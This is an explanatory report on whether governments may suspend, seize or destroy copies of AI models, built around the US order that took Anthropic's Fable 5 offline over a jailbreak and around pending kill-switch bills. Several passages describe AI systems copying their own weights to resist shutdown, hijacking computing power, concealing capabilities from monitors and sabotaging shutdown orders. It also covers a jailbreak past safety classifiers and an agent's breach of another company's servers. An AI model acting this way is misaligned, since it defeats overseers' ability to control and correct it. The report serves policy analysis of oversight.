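# Are frontier AI models dangerous enough for the state to seize or destroy their copies?

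## What does it mean to seize or destroy copies of an AI model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a set of computer files. The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. In June 2026, a US government order took offline one such model, Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic. By July, members of Congress had drafted bills on shutting models down in an emergency.

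A state can suspend, seize or destroy an AI model. Suspension stops use of the model, but someone keeps its weights so that service can resume. Seizure gives the state custody or control of the weights, or of the machines that hold them. Destruction deletes the weights, so that nobody can run the model again without retraining it. An argument that justifies suspension may be far too weak to justify destruction, and the case for any of the three depends partly on what a copy is and who has it.

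### Why one model has many copies

Training starts from weights that encode nothing useful. The developer's computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open report on this process by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in the first stage alone. Developers spread this work over thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, because it would otherwise take far too long.

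Running the finished model is a much smaller job than training it. The machine holds the weights in memory and calculates each token of the answer, without then working out corrections to the weights. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives tens of thousands of GPUs as a common figure for training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and a few dozen for each running instance. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper urging governments to keep the option of restraining AI, gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. He cites the Epoch essay, so the two estimates are not independent. Experience with smaller budgets also suggests that running a model takes relatively little hardware. According to *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a test of coding models, a compressed 480 GB version of the trillion-parameter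 model Kimi K2.5 just fits on two linked desktop Macs costing about 22,000 Australian dollars.

The gap could narrow, because some models do better the longer they compute on each question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, concludes that if performance comes to rely on this, each copy will need more computing power and fewer copies can run at once.

Copying begins during training. Developers typically keep many instances of the weights on different hardware, as Barnett points out, and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different points in training. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for six models, 68 of them for the largest, plus 23 compressed builds. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 GB, which fits on a portable drive. After training, there are also copies in backups and on the servers that answer users.

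An agency that ordered "the model" deleted would have to specify which versions it meant. A checkpoint from the middle of training is less capable than the finished model, but it may also lack the training to refuse harmful requests, which developers add late.

### Who holds the copies

The simplest case is a hosted model whose weights stay on servers that the developer runs. Users send requests over a network and get answers, but they never have the weights. The developer can stop every running copy, so the state would need to order only one company to do so.

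Cloud partners also hold copies of many hosted models. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to its documentation, *Data protection*, the developer delivers a model and AWS makes a "deep copy" of the software into accounts that AWS owns, one for each developer in each region. The developer has no access to those accounts. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* names Anthropic's Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1, as models on the service. On that description, Anthropic could not delete AWS's copies by itself, so an order would have to name AWS too, or rely on a contract between the two companies. Customers who license a model to run on their own machines hold still more copies. If a developer has shared weights with a limited group, Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but would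 find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them. A recent example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI cannot remotely disable a copy on someone else's disk. People can also modify the copies they download. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open AI search systems, reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model by training Kimi K3 further. It also describes the Thomson models, which were built from the open Qwen weights using no more than 368 GPUs at any stage. A statute would have to settle whether such modified models still count as "copies" of the original.

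A physical product is easier to recall than a downloaded AI model in one important respect, because every unit collected leaves one fewer in circulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approving AI models before release, opens with a toxic medicine that killed over 100 Americans in 1937. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they retrieved the 234 gallons that remained. Seizing one download of a model leaves the others in place, and people can make new copies from any of them.

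The state may not know where the copies are, because a thief has taken the weights or a model is running on machines that its operators never authorised. Barnett describes future systems that might acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. That would be an extreme form of loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the theft of weights and loss of control as "critical safety incidents". An order to stop is of little use in these cases, because there is nobody to receive it who would cooperate. The state would have to find the machines before it could seize or destroy the copies.

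### The ladder of state action

The idea of graded responses to a dangerous model in use goes back to a paper for companies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response from cybersecurity and sorted a developer's options into five groups:

1. restrictions on particular users;
2. limits on how often or how widely people may use the model;
3. limits on its capabilities or features;
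4. limits on what people may use it for;
5. shutdown, which covers pulling the model from the market, cutting the power, decommissioning it (deletion or physical destruction included) and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

They called this a toolbox, and their hypothetical cases combine the tools. In one, agents built on a company's model run a campaign to destabilise a small nation's government. The company lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. In another, a model hijacks other users' requests to get itself more computing power. An automatic limit halts the service for all but essential users, but the hijacking continues, so the security team shuts the model down before dawn while the chief executive is asleep.

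A government cannot simply take this list over. O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers who control access to their models, and they warned that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open ones. Seizure is missing, since a company has no need to seize its own files. A temporary halt and permanent destruction also share a group, which matters less when an owner is choosing for itself than when the state is choosing for the owner. Rearranged for a state, the ladder looks roughly like this:

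| Action | What stops | Who bears the loss | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Part of the volume of use | Heavy users first | Yes, by lifting the cap |
| Limiting users | Use by blocked people, or by everyone outside an approved list | Those users, including any whom officials block by mistake | Yes |
| Suspension | All use, while the weights stay intact | Every user, and the developer through lost revenue | Yes, though not the work that users lost meanwhile |
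| Market withdrawal | Supply to customers, with no date for return; the developer may still run the model itself | Customers who must rebuild on something else, and the developer | In law yes, but customers may have left |
| Seizure | The holder's control of the weights or machines, and use as well if the holder has no other copy | The owner, and anyone else whose work runs on the same machines | Yes, if the state keeps the weights intact and returns them |
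| Destruction | All future use of the deleted copies | The owner, every user, and investigators who needed the weights as evidence | Only by retraining, or from a copy that survived |

Restrictions on features and uses are among the mildest measures. A developer might filter out answers containing viral genome sequences, or stop the model from browsing the web, and leave everything else running.

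Shutting down a model can be disruptive even if the shutdown is reversible. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that few applications had come to depend on either by then. They expected companies to become less willing to pull models once other products relied on them, and warned that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

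If officials seize a model's weights only by copying them, the owner still has the model and can keep serving it. To stop the owner from running it, officials have to take every copy the owner can reach, take the machines, or add an order not to run the remaining copies. The government can also seize a model and keep the service running under its own control.

Destroying copies of a model differs from less severe measures because it can wipe out the results of training. An Epoch AI essay models a system's output as g(T) × I, where T is the computing power spent on training, I is the computing power available for running copies, and g(T) is how much useful work the training gets out of each unit of I. Throttling cuts I and suspension sets it to zero, but neither changes T, so the developer can restore the service by turning machines back on. Deletion erases the results of training only if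 it removes every copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that the last one is gone.

### What makes an order extraordinary

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, uses the 2023 vocabulary. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The measures include throttling and disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The bill covers companies that offer models through hosted services and similar channels, so it would not apply to a copy on a private hard drive. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights rather than destroy them.

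Companies withdraw models voluntarily for their own reasons, but an emergency order compels them to act quickly, before any hearing. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary for reconsideration and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and the petition would be considered denied if no answer came. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but it could be penalized up to $20 million for each day it failed to comply.

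The order also affects the model's users. Most of them will have done nothing wrong, and some will have built a business on the model. The bill gives them notice of the order "to the extent practicable", but the rights to petition and appeal belong to the company.

Officials have good reason to act quickly when harm is spreading by the hour. But they then act on evidence that nobody has yet challenged, which is a reason to prefer actions they can reverse.

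### Capability, risk and marginal risk

Suppose a model can talk a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. That is a capability, and a test can demonstrate it. Risk is how likely harm is and how large it would be, so it also depends on how many people want to do such a thing, whether the model's safeguards block their requests, and whether they can get the materials and manage the laboratory work. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is three in 10,000 with the model (the numbers are invented). Without it, the same people would turn to textbooks and rival models, and the chance would be two in 10,000. The marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds and the most that removing it could eliminate, is then one in 10,000.

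Writers often define dangerous models by capability alone. O'Brien and colleagues quote a definition under which a model is highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Barnett counts even a currently harmless model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm. These definitions are sensible for deciding which models to watch, but they are incomplete grounds for taking a model away from its users because they leave out the likelihood of harm and the alternatives.

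The Frontier Act comes closer to a marginal test. Its definition of risk excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (broadly, a large general-purpose model). The act therefore counts a library as an alternative source, but not a rival AI model. There is a case for this rule, because if developers could point to their competitors' models, no model would count as adding risk, however dangerous the models were together. But when an order targets one model, its competitors matter a great deal, because users can switch to them the same day.

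The decision to suspend, seize or destroy a model already in use depends on whether the danger is large enough, whether acting against the copies would reduce it, and whether that reduction would outweigh the disadvantages of acting. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

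## What happened when the US government forced Fable 5 offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. By the night of June 12 no customer could use it, and it stayed offline until July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

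### Three days on the market

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with heavy safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic described Fable's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April and judged too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Mainly the safeguards had changed by June, so the case for releasing Fable depended on them.

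The safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock something inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Much of the later argument was about which kind Amazon had found.

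Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan repeats a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have initiated the tests.

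Officials were already wary of Anthropic. A couple of weeks earlier, they had threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign entity had access to Mythos. The White House said the entity had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also cites a source close to Anthropic, who said it had cut off the customer, a global telecom firm, without needing the threat.

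On the morning of June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* links the 90-minute deadline to the formal order instead.) The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Willison (2026) had set a script to greet Fable 5 about once a minute, and it got its first refusal at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. The error message recommended Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that the order did not affect.

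Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. It allowed American citizens to keep using both. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, with no end date. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too and knew that the order would have this effect. On the morning's calls, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether before they mentioned foreigners, which supports that reading.

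### How export law reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules can require a licence to export sensitive civilian goods, and they cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* how the rules could apply to an AI model, and finds the legal framework plausible on its face.

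The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa opened a file of controlled weights in a California office, that would count as an export to France. This is why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

A new control normally goes through public rule-making, with notice and a chance to comment. The bureau can skip this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

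Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was of this kind. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on the section of the 2018 act that covers interim controls for emerging and foundational technologies, and on a regulation that lets the bureau demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be put to "military-intelligence" use. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance but did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

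All this works only if letting someone abroad use Fable 5 counts as an export, which is doubtful. When a user in Paris sends a hosted model a question, only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein considers what a control might cover:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would not reach the ordinary users of a hosted model. It would reach Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguards.
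- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. That might justify blocking certain answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if nobody could rely on Anthropic's filters to block them.
- **Any use of the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access, which it would have had less reason to do if existing law already covered it.

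The key sentence of the letter, as Bloomberg quoted it, requires a licence for the export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" but does not mention remote use. Anthropic described the letter as an order to end all access by foreign nationals. The letter could arguably be read more narrowly, but a company facing criminal penalties had good reason not to rely on that reading.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On June 18, Rep. Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues from both parties asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked what facts pointed to military-intelligence use. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. A negotiated settlement ended the controls and left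 the legal question open.

### What Amazon's jailbreak showed

David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused.

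Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, described a much smaller problem. The company wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and none had yet found a universal jailbreak.

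On June 30 Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

If these results are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal at stake, but outside specialists supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask. An open letter against the order had over 40 signatories by June 14 and eventually more than 100, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge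 feds not to block Fable access*.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the letter. He told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these demonstrations, and defenders use them to understand what they need to protect. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Fable could not find all the security bugs in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) if given the whole kernel, and that Amazon did not claim it could.

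The outside support has limits. Moussouris got the report from one party to the dispute, and most signatories probably never saw it. The Miami Herald also reports that she told the Washington Examiner the technique was a way past Fable's guardrails to the broader capabilities of the underlying Mythos model. That description sounds more serious than her other remarks.

The two sides were also applying different tests. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is a judgement about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic was comparing other models with what Fable had done in response to Amazon's prompts. Both could be right about their own question. Amazon's results would bear on the government's question if its trick, or some variation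 on it, would have unlocked the model's more dangerous abilities, but no public evidence shows that it would have.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's report of CAISI's opinion, not a published evaluation. If it is accurate, it considerably weakens the government's case.

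It is less clear whether Anthropic refused to help. The company evidently declined to pull the model when officials first asked. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic said it never refused to resolve the matter. A company can refuse to withdraw a product and still be willing to repair it, a distinction Sacks's account does not make.

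The government did not disclose a specific threat, a technical finding, or the criteria it had applied. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Such use would have been a far better reason for urgency than a demonstration by friendly researchers. But as Nolan notes, Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

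### The terms of Fable's return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued for two weeks. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

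The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users therefore lost some usefulness for very little safety if Anthropic was right that the behaviour was routine defensive work. If the government was right, the fix closed one route past the safeguards, but it was still unclear how many others there were.

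Lutnick also attached conditions. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists them from his letter: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would stay confined to approved US organisations. In its own, more detailed post, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research. Most of these commitments concern future models rather than the flaw that Amazon reported.

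Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

1. how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, weaker AI models included;
2. how many different offensive tasks it works for;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
4. how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first. A scale like this would have given officials and the company a specific point to debate on June 12. But a government could hardly rely on scores that developers assign to their own products.

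The suspension left Fable 5's weights intact. Anthropic restored service within a day of the controls ending, and the repair was to a separate filter. Neither Anthropic's posts nor the press reports describe the government taking custody of any weights or machines, or anyone deleting a copy. Access also had to resume on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the suspension had affected customers there too. The case is therefore a precedent for suspending a hosted model, but it does not support the view that a state may seize or destroy one, or could do so effectively.

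### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Users had had access for only three days, too little time to rebuild a business around it, and older models remained available. Suspending a model after a year in service would probably do much more damage.

Cyber defenders had the most specific complaint. They argued in their letter that the order took the best tools from people repairing software while attackers kept access to models nearly as good. Stamos told Axios that Chinese open models were not far behind Fable at analysing security flaws. Partners Anthropic had selected for their defensive work also lost Mythos 5, which they had just received. It is unknown how many repairs the order delayed.

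Al Carns, a member of the UK Parliament whom Nolan quotes, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The order therefore interrupted their use, but his statement doesn't show that any patient was harmed. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said the episode showed that AI was infrastructure as essential as electricity, and that others could cut off whatever they controlled. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. The order treated a hospital in London, the capital of a close ally, the same way as a user in a hostile state. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China.

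The suspension sent Anthropic's paying customers elsewhere while competitors caught up, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* points out. The suspension came weeks after the company filed confidentially to go public. Many of its foreign-born employees also lost access to the models they needed for their work.

### Was the order justified?

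The order can be defended by pointing to Anthropic's own caution. In April the company judged a model of similar ability too dangerous for general release. In June it released one with safeguards, while conceding that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. One of its investors then reported a way past the safeguards. Officials heard this on a Thursday and could not know how much further the technique went. Finding out would take days of testing, and nobody can recall a working cyberattack tool once it has spread. Suspending the model gave officials time without destroying anything. They also made a request before issuing the order, and they had no law written for the purpose to use instead.

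One official also told Axios, which Transformer cites, that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. On this view, the jailbreak did not have to be severe to justify the lockdown, because the government needed only a short head start over attackers.

I find no comparable defence of the order's scope.

The order also covered Mythos 5, even though that model had fewer safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat and went only to vetted partners. The order applied to foreigners, but nationality was a poor proxy for danger, since an American criminal could have used Amazon's prompts as easily as a foreign one. These choices make more sense as consequences of using export law, which applies to foreigners, than as responses to the risk.

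Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects to how the government acted. Officials intervened after the release, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, against a company they were already feuding with. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The government published no reasons for the order, so outsiders could not determine its motive. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security.

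The order may also make future dangers harder to spot, because a developer that expects a vulnerability report to lead to a shutdown has a reason not to share it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said the officials had not objected.

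The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a deployed model. They would send the finding to the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have affected Fable 5, which was back in 19 days, but the required finding would have mattered a great deal because nobody has publicly shown that the model was causing such harm on June 12. However, requiring ongoing harm would also prevent officials from acting before a model's first successful misuse, even if that misuse could be catastrophic.

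## What danger do AI laws and bills require before a shutdown?

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5 and never had to say publicly how dangerous the model was. Other laws, bills and proposals deal with dangerous models more directly. The EU's AI Act is in force. In early December 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act were still before Congress, and California's plan for emergency shutdowns was only a recommendation to the state's legislature.

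Some AI laws and bills would let officials order a shutdown only after harm has occurred, while others would let them act on evidence that harm is imminent.

### Two bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to large commercial systems. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year.

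The words "such technology" could leave a large gap in the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes them to mean the particular system. A new model would then be exempt until at least the January after its release, because it would have earned nothing the year before, and Fable 5 would have been outside the bill until 2027. If the words mean all of a company's systems above the cost threshold, revenue from Anthropic's older models would count, and the bill could have covered Fable 5 from its first day. The second reading makes more sense in a bill about the most advanced systems, but the drafters should make that meaning explicit.

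The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text in the U.S. House of Representatives is narrower. Before ordering anything, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

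1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
2. conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
3. the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

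Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, and one that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context". If a criminal jailbreaks a model and gets it to probe a power company's network, the model is working towards a goal its developer did not intend, against the developer's instructions, and critical infrastructure is involved. Read literally, the definition makes this a loss-of-control scenario even if the attack fails. The main limit on the Secretary would then be that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

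The bill is much stricter about where an incident happens. It excludes anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. It may therefore not cover the incident that did most to draw attention to it, an autonomous agent's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved a model that the company had not released. A government lawyer could reply that red-teaming must take place in a "controlled environment", and that another company's servers are not one. But the breach might still count as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the bill applies only if the company offers the technology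 to third parties.

On the public evidence, it probably would not have authorised the Fable 5 order either, because Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak while testing the model. If a hostile group had used the same jailbreak, as officials reportedly suspected, the Secretary would have had a much stronger case that a covered incident had occurred.

Once there is such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to stop running the system, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The order would stay in effect while the Secretary reconsidered it. The bill does not specify whether a court could pause the order during an appeal, though federal appeals courts can ordinarily pause agency orders. It sets no expiry date and does not require the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed. The Secretary must report each order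 to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

The company would have to preserve the weights and the telemetry, which is the system's records of its own activity. The department would check compliance through audits, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Inspectors could look at the machines, but the emergency power doesn't authorize them to take the weights.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which should help him get it a hearing next year.

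The Frontier Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day, would let officials act before an incident. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. This description covers only development, so it is unclear whether the Secretary could also stop a model already in use.

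The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also narrows what counts as a catastrophic risk. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The second exclusion could start many arguments about AI agents, which do nearly everything through other software. If an agent runs a publicly available hacking tool, the agent's developer will say that the tool did the damage.

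*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined AI package. The Frontier Act could also weaken state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but a week later she had not published matching bill text.

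### California's proposal

California tried to legislate for shutdowns with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The bill also covered some modified models, those made by training a covered model further with more than a set amount of computing power and at a cost of more than $10 million. A full shutdown meant stopping training and stopping the copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to track down copies held by others.

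Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in that it would require a developer to disclose whether it could shut down a model under its control, but would not require it to have that ability.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves chemical or biological weapons, or causes over $1 billion in losses from theft or damage. Developers need to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has come about, so an agent could break into another company's computers without the developer having to report it.

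After several such break-ins, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to reconsider the idea he had vetoed. They published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, independent organisations would check that companies met them, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

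Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control before ordering a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency. They would have to use the least restrictive measures that could remove the threat, and they would have to withdraw the order once the danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

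Most of these conditions have no counterpart in the federal Kill Switch Act, which applies only if a described event has happened. Under California's proposal, officials would have to judge what is likely to happen next. That is harder to establish, so it matters more that the proposal sets a standard of evidence. If a company's monitoring showed someone using a model to complete the last steps towards a biological weapon, California could act at once on good evidence of an imminent attack. The federal bill's harm provision would not apply until 10 people had died, so before then officials would have to argue that one of the bill's other three categories fitted.

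The state would normally give the developer the first chance to fix the problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan, says that it would also apply when a company is unable to do so. A bill should cover both cases, because a developer that has lost control of a model may cooperate fully and still need help.

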